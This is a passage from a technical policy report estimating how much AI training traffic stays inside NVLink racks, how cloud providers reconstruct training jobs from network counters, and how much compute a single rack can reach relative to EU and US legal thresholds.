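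Message sizes in a recent benchmark allow a rough estimate of tensor parallelism's share of training traffic. Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy*, ran real collectives on several clusters, including a GB300 NVL72 rack, but replaced the computation with timed pauses. For the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, they used a gradient message of 4.4 GB per GPU and a tensor-parallel message of 33.6 MB, which is sent far more often. Each GPU handles 10 of the model's 80 layers and processes 16 small batches per update. At the usual four tensor-parallel messages per layer and batch, that comes to 640 messages and 21.5 GB. Pipeline messages add about 4.3 GB. Tensor parallelism would then account for about 70% of the bytes, close to the 75% that Wang and colleagues calculated for other models. Its share would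 be higher with more small batches per update.

### Mixture-of-experts models

The models above are dense, meaning they use all their weights for every token. Mixture-of-experts models add an all-to-all exchange, which carries tokens to their experts and back.

With 8-GPU servers, most of this traffic had to cross the fabric. Wang and colleagues also modeled a small mixture-of-experts model on 16 servers, with one expert on each of 128 GPUs. If tokens spread evenly over the experts, each GPU sends the same amount to each of the 127 others. Only 7 of those are in the same server, so 94% of the all-to-all traffic leaves the server.

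Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion weights, on 2,048 GPUs in 8-GPU servers, with expert groups of 64 GPUs that each spanned eight servers. For each GPU, 56 of the 63 others in its group are in other servers, so if routing is even, 89% of the expert traffic crosses the fabric. The same group would fit in one NVL72 rack, and none of its expert traffic would cross the fabric.

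NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on the company's training software, compares DeepSeek-V3 on both kinds of hardware. Before optimization, the expert all-to-all took around 20% of training time when the groups stayed in an NVL72 and 40% to 60% when they spanned H100 servers. NVIDIA also measured how long it takes to send out one batch of tokens, in microseconds, with its standard software:

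| GPUs in the expert group | GB200 NVL72 | H100 servers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 735 | 1,265 |
| 16 | 743 | 5,774 |
| 32 | 769 | 8,059 |
| 64 | 930 | 9,164 |

On the H100 servers, the time more than quadruples when the group grows from 8 to 16 GPUs and no longer fits in one server. On the GB200, it barely changes at that point and is only about a quarter higher with 64 GPUs. This is strong evidence that the traffic has moved to NVLink, although the measurements are of time rather than bytes.

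A DeepSeek-V3 training step with 8,192 sequences, the number in NVIDIA's runs, generates about 880 TB of all-to-all traffic, assuming 4,096 tokens per sequence. NVIDIA's formula estimates the data that one GPU sends in an all-to-all by multiplying its number of tokens, the number of experts per token, the count of numbers that represent each token, and the fraction that goes to other GPUs. With 4,096 tokens, 8 experts per token, 7,168 numbers per token and 2 bytes per number, this gives 0.46 GB. The model has 58 expert layers, and each needs one transfer out and one back in both the forward and backward passes, so one sequence generates 232 transfers and about 107 GB.

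Almost none of this traffic leaves the rack in NVIDIA's layout for 256 GB200 GPUs. The layout has four pipeline stages of 64 GPUs, and each stage must have its own rack because each expert group stays on NVLink. The software splits the model into 16 segments and assigns them to the stages in rotation, so each sequence's data moves between racks 15 times in the forward pass and 15 times in the backward pass. Each transfer is 59 MB, and together they total about 14 TB per training step, or 1.6% of the combined expert and pipeline traffic.

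The gradients in this layout do not need to leave their racks. The job has only one copy of each expert, so there are no other copies to combine gradients with, and the 64 copies of each attention layer are all in the same rack. If this inference from the published settings is correct, a job can fill four racks without any large gradient exchange between them. The rule that each rack sends out a full set of gradients applies when every rack holds at least one complete copy of the model, so this layout is an exception.

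Larger jobs put gradient traffic back on the fabric. If a developer runs four copies of this layout on 1,024 GPUs with the same number of sequences per step, each copy has about 1.3 TB of gradients to combine with the others, which puts about 8 TB on the fabric. With the pipeline traffic, the fabric would carry about 22 TB, or 2.5% of the total. On 8-GPU servers, the simplest way of sending tokens would also put nearly 800 TB of expert traffic on the fabric. Newer software reduces that figure by not sending the same token to a server more than once, and lower precision would reduce it further. Even so, moving a mixture-of-experts model to NVL72 racks probably cuts fabric traffic by a factor in the tens, compared with a factor of nine for the dense example.

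How much traffic stays inside the rack depends on whether the expert group fits there. If the 128-GPU group that Wang and colleagues modeled occupied 64 GPUs in each of two racks, about half of its all-to-all traffic would still cross the fabric between racks. NVIDIA advises developers to keep tensor and expert parallelism within the NVLink domain and to use pipeline parallelism when a job needs more GPUs.

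Long texts create another kind of heavy traffic because context parallelism divides a long sequence among several GPUs, which then have to exchange data in every attention layer. In *ChipLight*, Bai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) simulated the training of Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, on 1,024 processors. Tensor parallelism generally produced the most traffic, followed closely by context and expert parallelism, while data and pipeline parallelism produced the least. A rack that holds only the tensor-parallel groups would therefore leave a lot of traffic on the fabric. But NVIDIA's layout for the same model with sequences of 131,072 tokens has 32 GPUs in each pipeline stage, so even the context-parallel traffic can stay inside a rack.

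### Evidence from racks in use

NVIDIA's account of a record-setting DeepSeek-V3 run on GB300 racks is consistent with the calculation. NVIDIA writes that tensor-parallel and expert traffic stay inside the rack and describes the traffic between racks as "lighter and less frequent". NVIDIA has an interest in presenting its racks well, but its published layouts support the description. Going from 256 to 1,024 GPUs reduced the speed of each GPU by only 1.5%. NVIDIA explains that gradient traffic stays "hidden behind compute", meaning that the GPUs send it while they are calculating and so lose little time. This traffic still passes through the network cards, and port counters would record it.

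A second NVIDIA post includes sample output from NCCL Inspector, a tool that reports on a running job's communication. On an NVL72 machine, the output lists a group of 64 GPUs as a single node. A compute tray has only 4 GPUs, so the tool seems to count the whole NVLink domain as one node. The output also lists a group of 32 GPUs on four nodes that was performing a reduce-scatter, the collective used in phases 1 and 2 of the gradient exchange. If that group had 8 GPUs in each rack, the fabric's share of its traffic would be 3/31 by the formula, or about 10%.

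In the same post, NVIDIA deliberately slowed the network during a large pre-training job, and each GPU's speed fell about 13%, from about 310 to 268 trillion operations per second. The job evidently still sent enough data between domains for the slower network to delay it.

Companies have also trained on far more racks than these tests used. CoreWeave, a cloud provider, ran a benchmark with the dense model Llama 3.1 405B on 4,096 GPUs in GB300 racks, and fitted the tensor, pipeline and context parallelism to the rack. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a full pre-training run that lasted 21.9 days on 6,144 GB300 GPUs. The network between that cluster's racks gave each GPU 400 Gb/s, half of what NVIDIA lists for the GB300, so NVLink was 18 times as fast as the network rather than the usual 9. The cluster's designers apparently expected the heaviest traffic to stay inside the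 racks, although bandwidth alone doesn't show how much data moved between them.

Existing data may allow a direct count of the traffic that stays inside the rack. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026) describes more than 2 TB of detailed communication traces collected from the training of Grok, xAI's 314-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model, on 4,096 GPUs in Microsoft Azure's GB200 racks. With a record of which GPU was in which rack, researchers could separate the transfers that crossed the fabric from those that did not.

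None of this applies to training on 8-GPU servers, which developers still use. For example, the main experiments in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* ran on servers with eight B300 GPUs, which are from the same generation as the GB300. When expert groups span many such servers, a provider could still see most of the expert traffic.

There is less evidence about other vendors' large domains. According to *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (2026), Huawei designed CloudMatrix384 mainly for running finished models, especially those with many experts, although the hardware is also attractive for training. The share formula should apply there too, since it depends only on how many members of a group are in each domain, but the table's 0.24% for 384 processors is only a calculation.

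Domains may also stop growing before they reach 1,152 GPUs. Devraj and colleagues measured about 300,000 collectives on servers with up to 8 GPUs and found that the GPUs often waited for the slowest one in the group. Their model predicts that this waiting time grows with domain size. They then simulated domains with a fixed amount of switch capacity. At the highest capacity they tested, the best domain size was 56 GPUs, compared with 96 if they ignored the waiting. If designers act on such results, the fabric's share of gradient traffic may stay closer to the NVL72's 1.4% than to the 0.07% calculated for a 1,152-GPU domain.

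## What the traffic between racks still reveals

A training job that fills many NVL72 racks usually has to combine its gradients over the scale-out fabric. This exchange is a small share of the job's traffic, but it is large in absolute terms and very regular, so a provider with fast enough measurements could probably notice it. At least two cloud companies already work out the structure of training jobs from network data, but those two knew in advance that the jobs were training, and neither has published tests on NVL72 racks.

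### Signals at the edge of the rack

The most distinctive signal is the traffic's regular rhythm. Varble and Soundar (2026), in *AMD Instinct™ Network Traffic, Congestion Trends, and Harmonics in Scale-Out Networks*, describe GPUs that all send at full speed while they synchronize and leave the network nearly idle while they compute. The cycle repeats every few seconds to minutes, depending on model size. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary cloud traffic, which is predictable in aggregate but random in its details. Rhythm alone doesn't prove that a job is training, though, since scientific computing produces similar bursts (*Characterizing the Impact of Congestion in Modern HPC Interconnects*, 2026).

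The racks in a training job also keep the same pace, because none of them can finish a step until all have contributed their gradients. *EROICA* (2025), a study of faults in large training jobs, describes a job with about 3,400 workers in which three had a slow connection and the rest had to wait for them in every step. If the bursts from 50 racks all slow down at the same moment, the racks are probably working on the same job.

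Flow records would show a third pattern, with nearly all the traffic running along rails (between GPUs in the same position in different racks). This is limited evidence of training, because common communication libraries create the pattern automatically. They move data over NVLink to a GPU in the same position as the destination GPU before sending it across the fabric, so any job that uses them, including inference, may look similar. The tenant's settings also affect the pattern, and *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* cautions that the wiring alone doesn't show which network card a transfer used.

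The size of the bursts may reveal the approximate size of the model. *The Life of a Token* estimates the size of a full set of gradients as the number of weights multiplied by the bytes per gradient. A provider could work backward from the bytes that leave each rack, but it would have to guess the precision of the gradients. Its estimate would also be too low if each copy of the model spans several racks.

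The provider mainly loses information about the layout inside the rack. A rack that holds one copy of a model split over 72 GPUs sends out about as much gradient data as a rack with nine copies on 8 GPUs each. The provider also can't measure the traffic within each layer, so more tokens per step show up only as a longer wait between gradient bursts.

For mixture-of-experts models, moving the expert traffic inside the rack should make gradient bursts easier for the provider to pick out on the fabric. In the 1,024-GPU DeepSeek-V3 example above, gradients make up more than a third of the fabric traffic with NVL72 racks. On 8-GPU servers using the simplest way of sending tokens, they would make up about 1%.

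Tenants do not always achieve this separation. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the software for one training setup on GB200 racks assigned work without regard to rack boundaries, so expert groups could silently spread over several racks and communicate over InfiniBand. Placing each group in a single rack raised throughput by 20%. A provider may therefore see more traffic between racks from tenants who place their work carelessly.

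### How providers reconstruct training jobs

Alibaba Cloud built a system called SkeletonHunter to find network faults in its training service. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *SkeletonHunter*, explain that the company cannot look inside tenants' models for privacy reasons, so it infers which GPUs need to communicate and tests only the connections between them. The inference works like this:

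1. The system measures the traffic through each network card once a second.
2. A short-time Fourier transform, a standard method in signal processing, converts these readings into a description of how often the bursts repeat and how this changes over time.
3. A clustering algorithm groups cards with similar patterns. Cards in the same group probably serve the same part of the model in different copies.
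4. The number of cards in a group gives the number of copies. Dividing the total number of GPUs by it gives the number of GPUs per copy.
5. Small delays between the bursts of different groups reveal the order of the pipeline stages.

For a job with 512 GPUs and eight copies of the model, the algorithm should find 64 groups of eight GPUs. It looks for groups of similar size and does not put two GPUs from the same server in one group.

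The service has more than 40,000 GPUs and a similar number of network cards, and runs about 2,000 training jobs at once. Liu and colleagues evaluated the system on a cluster of more than 4,000 servers with eight network cards each. The system found 4,816 network failures over six months. It caught 99.3% of the failures the company knew about, and 98.2% of its alarms were correct. It located the faulty component with 95.7% accuracy.

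These figures measure how well the system finds faults, not how well it recognizes training. Alibaba Cloud's records supply the list of training jobs and their GPUs, so the system never has to separate training from inference. Liu and colleagues also give no accuracy figure for the inferred layouts. The system missed few faults, which is indirect evidence that the layouts are mostly right, since it would presumably miss more if it tested the wrong connections.

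More direct evidence comes from Huawei Cloud. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used records of individual data flows, which network switches had copied to a separate server. From one minute of records, the software correctly identified 19 training jobs in a cluster of 2,880 GPUs. It then classified pairs of communicating GPUs as data-parallel or pipeline-parallel by flow size, since pipeline transfers have a consistent size while gradient exchanges produce flows of several sizes. On five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, it classified every pair correctly. In another test, the training timeline it reconstructed was within 0.3% of the job's own logs.

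This is strong evidence that a provider can recover a training job's structure without the tenant's help. But Jiang and colleagues tested the software only on a training platform, and it might easily make mistakes on inference. A pair of inference servers that exchanged data in several different sizes would probably count as data parallelism under its rule.

### Whether these methods would work on 72-GPU racks

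Alibaba Cloud's basic measurement should still work on an NVL72, because each GPU in the rack has its own network card and the gradient bursts still repeat. The grouping step would need changes. It never puts two cards from one server in the same group, which makes sense if the server's GPUs hold different parts of the model. But with 8-way tensor parallelism, an NVL72 can hold nine copies of a model, and the nine cards whose GPUs hold the same part belong in one group. If the provider treated the whole rack as one server, the grouping step would put those cards in different groups. Treating each 4-GPU compute tray as a server would work for this layout, but not for one in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model.

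The method also depends on cards behaving differently. When pipeline stages are on separate servers, their bursts come at slightly different times. If all the stages fit in one rack, the fabric may carry little except gradients, and all 72 cards could show nearly the same pattern. The provider could probably still tell which racks belong to a job and how often they synchronize, but not how the tenant has divided the model inside them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that new forms of parallelism can confuse their system even on ordinary servers.

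Huawei Cloud's software could split one job into several if a provider listed every compute tray as a server. The software first groups GPUs that exchange data over the fabric, then merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers, because traffic inside a server doesn't pass through the network switches. A job whose GPUs used the fabric only to reach GPUs in the same position in other racks would probably appear as 18 separate jobs, one for each tray position. Listing racks as servers would fix this, although the software might then merge two jobs that share the same racks. These problems seem manageable, but solving them wouldn't recover information that never reaches the fabric.

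### A gradient burst at different counter speeds

Whether a provider notices the rhythm depends heavily on how often it reads its counters. Suppose a tenant trains Llama 3.1 405B on many GB200 racks, each with a complete copy of the model. The model has just under 406 billion weights, so a full set of gradients in 16-bit precision (2 bytes per number) is about 812 GB. Each rack's 72 network cards can send 400 Gb/s each, or 3.6 TB/s together.

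If switches in the fabric add up the gradients, as some InfiniBand switches can, each rack sends its 812 GB once, which takes 0.23 seconds at full speed. With ring-style algorithms, the GPUs add up the gradients, so each rack sends almost twice as much, up to 1.6 TB, which takes 0.45 seconds.

Suppose also that a training step takes 10 seconds, which is typical of the job in *EROICA*. With the longer burst and no other traffic, the rack's counters would show roughly the following:

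| Time between readings | Average use of the rack's network capacity |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | Close to 100% for four or five readings, then zero for about 95 |
| 1 second | About 45% for one reading, then zero for nine |
| 10 seconds | About 4.5% in every reading |
| 60 seconds | About 4.5% in every reading |

A one-minute reading averages six bursts with more than 57 seconds of no traffic. A constant flow of about 160 GB/s would give the same reading, so it doesn't show the bursts' timing. Even one-second readings understate the peaks of short bursts. In Alibaba Cloud's data, the traffic of a typical job peaked at 15 Gb/s per card, although Liu and colleagues say the true peak was close to the card's full speed.

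*SAKURAONE* reports one-minute readings from a cluster of 8-GPU servers. In a job on 64 servers, the highest average for a network port was 22.6 GB/s, counting both directions, on ports that can carry 100 GB/s. At about the same time, NVLink was carrying 502 GB/s per GPU. The network's true peaks may have been higher.

Real bursts are also less distinct than in the example. Software often sends gradients while the GPUs are still computing, and for one model Raffi and colleagues divided them into 50 portions. If the same 1.6 TB took three seconds to send, the network would run at 15% of capacity for that time instead of 100% for 0.45 seconds. One-second counters would still show this pattern. Pipeline traffic between racks could fill some of the gaps. When *SAKURAONE* profiled one GPU in a 256-GPU training run, pipeline transfers took 91% of its communication time and the gradient all-reduce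 took less than 4%. Those figures measure time, not bytes, but they suggest that the fabric may be far from idle between gradient exchanges.

Counters read once a minute are still somewhat useful. If dozens of racks start sending at the same time, move nearly equal amounts of data every minute and continue for weeks, the provider has good reason to suspect a single large job, because demand for an inference service usually varies over the day. But this pattern is a much weaker basis for a decision than a visible ten-second cycle, and Liu and colleagues show that a large provider can collect readings every second.

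### Other jobs that look similar

Inference can produce large bursts between racks too. When a language model answers a request, it first processes the whole prompt (prefill) and then generates the answer one token at a time (decode). During prefill, it stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache. Many services run the two stages on separate GPUs, so they send the cache across a network. *ARK* (2026) cites Moonshot AI's Kimi chatbot and a 96-GPU deployment of DeepSeek-V3 as examples.

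These transfers can last as long as a gradient burst. *Lynx* (2026) gives the example of a 23.5 GB cache for a long prompt, which takes about two seconds to send at 100 Gb/s. A single 400 Gb/s card could send it in just under half a second, about as long as the gradient exchange in the example above. However, a gradient exchange uses all 72 cards in every participating rack at once.

Timing is probably the best way to tell cache transfers from the gradient exchanges of training. A cache transfer starts when a prompt is ready, and its size depends on that prompt. *TokenScale* (2025) found irregular bursts of requests in records from real services. In one set of records, about a quarter of the requests exceeded what a system with three times the usual capacity could handle. The destinations of cache transfers can also change. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026)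 explains that some services choose a decode machine for each turn of a conversation based on how busy each one is. In training, the same GPUs normally exchange data in every step. Cache transfers also run mostly in one direction, from prefill to decode, while a gradient exchange sends similar amounts both ways.

A provider could miss these distinctions if it relies on slow counters or if a busy service handles so many requests that their bursts blend together. Some services also send the cache layer by layer during prefill, which spreads each transfer over a longer time.

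Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it combines training and inference. In a common setup, one group of GPUs runs the model to produce answers, and a second group uses those answers to update the model's weights, then sends the new weights to the first group. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) notes that this transfer normally happens after every update. For a model with 405 billion weights in 16-bit precision, one copy of the weights is 812 GB, the same size as a set of gradients. From outside, the regular transfers could look a lot like ordinary training, except that most of the data flows from the second group to the first.

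Even this signal may become harder to detect. *WeightBridge* (2026) describes software that can send weights while the GPUs continue working, which would make the transfers less abrupt. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reduced the data sent by up to about 100 times without changing the resulting weights. A 100-fold reduction would shrink the 812 GB to about 8 GB. Trainers spread across several racks would still send traffic between them, because they have to combine gradients.

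An inference cluster that serves customers can also be part of a training run. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an inference system that serves customers and also generates answers for reinforcement learning. The trainers run on separate GPUs and send updated weights to the inference machines while training continues. A provider that saw only the inference machines might reasonably conclude that they were serving customers, and miss that they were also supporting training.

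### What a quiet fabric means

The larger scale-up domain makes network traffic hardest to interpret when little of it leaves the rack. With 8-GPU servers, little traffic between servers suggested that each job used no more than one server. With NVL72 racks, little traffic between racks could also mean a 72-GPU training run or inference on a very large model. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) reports tests of layers from two large mixture-of-experts models on a GB200 rack, where the GPUs exchanged tokens over NVLink. A hundred quiet racks might each be running a copy of a chatbot or a separate training job.

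| Job | Likely fabric traffic with 8-GPU servers | Likely fabric traffic with NVL72 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Training on thousands of GPUs | Regular gradient bursts, often with pipeline or expert traffic | Regular gradient bursts, often with pipeline traffic |
| Training on 72 GPUs | Regular bursts among nine servers | Almost none if the job is in one rack |
| Inference with each copy of the model on 72 GPUs | Frequent exchanges among nine servers | Almost none if each copy is in one rack |
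| Inference with prefill and decode in different racks | Irregular cache transfers, often with expert traffic | Irregular cache transfers |
| Reinforcement learning | Weight transfers and traffic from both training and inference | Weight transfers, or almost none if everything is in one rack |

One case in the last row is plausible because the software in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* placed training and answer generation in the same NVLink domain. Some training methods also communicate rarely, even across many racks. For example, the method in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) exchanges compressed updates instead of full gradients.

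The storage network could help resolve some of these cases. *SAKURAONE* describes planning for a 70-billion-weight training job that would save checkpoints of several terabytes every hour. An inference service mostly loads its weights once and then exchanges small amounts of text with users. Regular large writes from an otherwise quiet rack would therefore be a reason to suspect training, although a tenant could make them harder to notice by saving checkpoints less often.

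## How much training fits in a single rack

How much training a provider could miss by watching only the scale-out fabric depends on how much fits inside one scale-up domain. In three months, one GB200 NVL72 can do enough computation to train a respectable small language model, but far too little to train a leading one. NVIDIA's newest rack comes much closer to the compute thresholds in current law, and Google's largest scale-up domains can already exceed them.

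### The calculation for a GB200 rack

Regulators usually measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how developers should apply the EU's AI Act, give a simple formula for the total:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of GPUs, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is the peak speed of each GPU, and U is utilization, the fraction of that peak the run achieves.

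NVIDIA lists a peak speed of 360 PFLOP/s for a GB200 NVL72 using 16-bit numbers (1 PFLOP/s is 10^15 operations per second), which is twice the peak for ordinary training. The listed figure assumes sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip half the multiplications if enough of the numbers are zero in a fixed pattern. Ordinary training doesn't meet this condition. SemiAnalysis lists 2.5 PFLOP/s per GPU without sparsity, or 180 PFLOP/s for all 72 GPUs. NVIDIA also lists 360 PFLOP/s for the GB300 rack and states in a footnote that this figure includes sparsity.

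A utilization of 40% is a reasonable assumption, since Meta reported between 38% and 43% when it trained its largest Llama 3 model. At 40%, a GB200 rack would perform 72 PFLOP/s in practice. It would take 16 days to perform 10^23 operations, 161 days for 10^24, 4.4 years for 10^25 and 44 years for 10^26.

Few developers would wait 4.4 years for a model, since better hardware and methods would overtake the run long before it finished. If 90 days is the practical limit, the rack can do about 5.6 × 10^23 operations, though a patient tenant could run it for longer.

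These runs are also cheap. At SemiAnalysis's listed retail price of $4.00 per GPU-hour, a run of 10^23 operations costs about $110,000 and one of 10^24 about $1.1 million. A provider that investigated only its largest customers, as Heim and colleagues suggested, would ignore a tenant who rents a single rack.

### Lower precision and newer racks

Developers increasingly train with 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, which GPUs process faster. The European Commission's guidelines count operations equally whatever their precision, so a developer who doubles a run's speed this way also reaches a legal threshold in half the time.

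The Vera Rubin NVL72 gains the most from lower precision. NVIDIA lists its dense training performance (without sparsity) as 288 PFLOP/s in 16-bit, 1,260 in 8-bit and 2,520 in 4-bit. The table below assumes 40% utilization.

| Rack and precision | Dense peak (PFLOP/s) | 10^23 | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, 16-bit | 180 | 16 days | 161 days | 4.4 years | 44 years |
| GB200, 8-bit | 360 | 8 days | 80 days | 2.2 years | 22 years |
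| GB200, 4-bit | 720 | 4 days | 40 days | 1.1 years | 11 years |
| Vera Rubin, 16-bit | 288 | 10 days | 100 days | 2.8 years | 28 years |
| Vera Rubin, 8-bit | 1,260 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 230 days | 6.3 years |
| Vera Rubin, 4-bit | 2,520 | 1.1 days | 11 days | 115 days | 3.1 years |

The GB300 matches the GB200's speed at 16-bit and 8-bit precision. NVIDIA says it reaches 1,080 PFLOP/s at 4-bit precision, which would cut the time for 10^25 operations to 268 days.

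The low-precision rows are probably optimistic, because faster arithmetic doesn't speed up the other things a GPU has to do, such as moving data. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 mostly in 8-bit, and its reported token count and GPU-hours imply that it achieved only about 17% of the hardware's 8-bit peak. In results that NVIDIA (2026) published for MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, Vera Rubin was 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast as the GB300 on three language-model tests with 64 or 72 GPUs. Its peak speed is 3.5 times as high in 8-bit and 2.3 times as high in 4-bit, so it seems to achieve a smaller fraction of its peak than the GB300 does.

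Even with that correction, a single Vera Rubin rack, the newest, could do all the computation needed to train DeepSeek-V3. The model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training computation is commonly approximated as six times the active weights times the tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek needed 2,048 GPUs and nearly two months for this in 2024. The rack could do it in 75 days at 40% utilization, or in just under six months at 17%.

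NVIDIA is shipping more than 1,000 of these racks a month, according to 박's *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (2026), a Korean news story about a company event in Washington.

### How large a model fits in memory

A model also has to fit in the rack's memory while it trains. With a standard method, each weight needs about 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that guide the updates. A GB200 rack has 13.4 TB of GPU memory, enough for the training state of about 840 billion weights. A Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 TB, enough for about 1.3 trillion.

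Those are upper limits, because the GPUs also have to store activations, the intermediate results that the backward step uses. DeepSeek-V3's training state would take up 10.7 TB, leaving less than 3 TB of a GB200 rack's GPU memory for activations. Developers can save space by discarding activations and recomputing them, which increases the amount of computation by up to a third. They can also store the running averages in fewer bytes, or move part of the training state to the CPUs' memory. A GB200 rack has another 17 TB of CPU memory, but the GPUs access it more slowly than their own.

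For most models, training time is a much tighter limit than memory. Suppose a tenant filled a GB200 rack's memory with a dense model of 840 billion weights and trained it in 16-bit for 90 days. The model would see only about 110 billion tokens, or one for every seven or eight weights. A common rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per weight. By that rule, the best model to train in the same 90 days would have about 68 billion weights and see 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training state would need only 1.1 TB.

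Mixture-of-experts models make better use of a rack's memory than dense models do. DeepSeek-V3, for example, nearly fills the memory of a GB200 rack but needs far less computation than a dense model of the same size.

### Legal thresholds at the end of 2026

The lower of the EU's two relevant thresholds, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines. They treat training above that amount as an indication that a model is general-purpose, provided it can generate language, or images or video from text. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a July update from the law firm Mayer Brown, still gives this figure after that year's amendments to the Act. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open-source models.

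The AI Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10^25. The law presumes that a model above that threshold poses systemic risk, and its developer must also evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

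The higher threshold may change. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments wanted the Commission to update the threshold because dozens of models would soon exceed it. The Commission had not committed to doing so.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect in January 2027. Neither these laws nor the EU thresholds require cloud providers to detect training, because the duties fall on the developer. The thresholds are useful here mainly for showing which training runs governments care about.

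A single GB200 rack can therefore exceed the EU's lower threshold in about two weeks, but it can't reach the higher one, 10^25 FLOP, in any practical time. A Vera Rubin rack could reach 10^25 in about four months if the developer trained in 4-bit and kept utilization at 40%. Finishing within 90 days would require 51% utilization, which would be technically impressive but is no longer far-fetched. NVIDIA has already used its 4-bit format to pre-train large models in the Nemotron 3 family. The 10^26 threshold remains out of reach for any single NVIDIA rack now on sale.

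For the 10^23 threshold, the Commission counts only computation that directly updates the model's weights. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts all computation meant to improve the model, including generating synthetic training data, unless that data is public. A tenant could therefore cross 10^25 before training alone uses that much computation.

### Training that a provider could miss

Small pre-training runs fit in one rack. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 7 × 10^23 operations. A GB200 rack could repeat this in about 116 days in 16-bit or 58 days in 8-bit. Specialized models can need less computation. The 2023 executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which a tenant could have exceeded on a single rack in just over two weeks.

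Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with further training, usually takes very little computation. A full fine-tune of a 70-billion-weight model on a billion tokens needs about 4 × 10^20 operations, which a GB200 rack can do in less than two hours. NVIDIA's benchmark runs include LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning, for a model of that size on 72 GPUs.

Under the EU rules, someone who modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the new version only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training, which excludes most fine-tuning. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original amount, the guidelines use a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which a Vera Rubin rack could reach in 77 days at 8-bit precision and 40% utilization.

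California's law, by contrast, adds the computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run. A tenant could therefore use a single rack to modify a model already above 10^26 operations, even though that rack could never have trained the model from scratch.

A single rack can also easily handle distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the output of a larger "teacher". Suppose a student with 8 billion weights trains on a trillion tokens generated by DeepSeek-V3. The training takes about 4.8 × 10^22 operations, or 8 days on a GB200 rack in 16-bit. Generating the text takes at least another 7.4 × 10^22 operations, and probably more rack time per operation, because generation uses GPUs less efficiently than training. The total is above 10^23, but only the student's training seems to count toward the lower EU threshold. The computation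 used to train the teacher doesn't count toward either threshold.

Reinforcement learning is perhaps the most important case, because it can add a lot of ability to an existing model with relatively little computation. DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 GPU-hours to turn DeepSeek-V3 into the reasoning model R1. On 72 of the same GPUs, which are two generations older than Vera Rubin, the same work would take 85 days. NVIDIA's benchmark results also include reinforcement learning on Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion weights, using 64 GPUs. Benchmark runs stop once the model reaches a set score, so they show that such a job fits in one rack but not how long a full run would take. Leading developers now use far more computation for reinforcement learning than DeepSeek did for R1, and those runs would not fit in one rack.

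### Larger domains from other companies

The 72-GPU limit applies only to NVIDIA's current racks. In a larger domain, a tenant could do more training without using the scale-out fabric. The table below shows how many GPUs one domain would need to finish a run in 90 days at 40% utilization.

| GPU and precision | GPUs for 10^25 in 90 days | GPUs for 10^26 in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| GB200, 16-bit | 1,290 | 12,900 |
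| GB200, 8-bit | 640 | 6,400 |
| Vera Rubin, 8-bit | 184 | 1,840 |
| Vera Rubin, 4-bit | 92 | 920 |

Google passed these sizes years ago with pods of its own AI chips, called TPUs. The chips in a pod exchange data over direct links and optical switches rather than the ordinary data center network. A TPU v4 pod had 4,096 chips, well before the first NVL72. Ironwood, a TPU that Google made generally available in November 2025, has up to 9,216 chips per pod and a peak of 42.5 exaFLOP/s (42,500 PFLOP/s) at 8-bit precision.

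Other companies' domains that are already in service are much closer to NVIDIA's in computing power:

| Domain | Processors | 10^25 in 16-bit | 10^25 in 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 4.4 years | 2.2 years |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 2.8 years | 230 days |
| Amazon Trainium3 UltraServer | 144 | 8.2 years | 2.2 years |
| Huawei CloudMatrix384 | 384 | 2.6 years | No 8-bit floating-point mode |
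| Google Ironwood pod | 9,216 | 14 days | 7 days |

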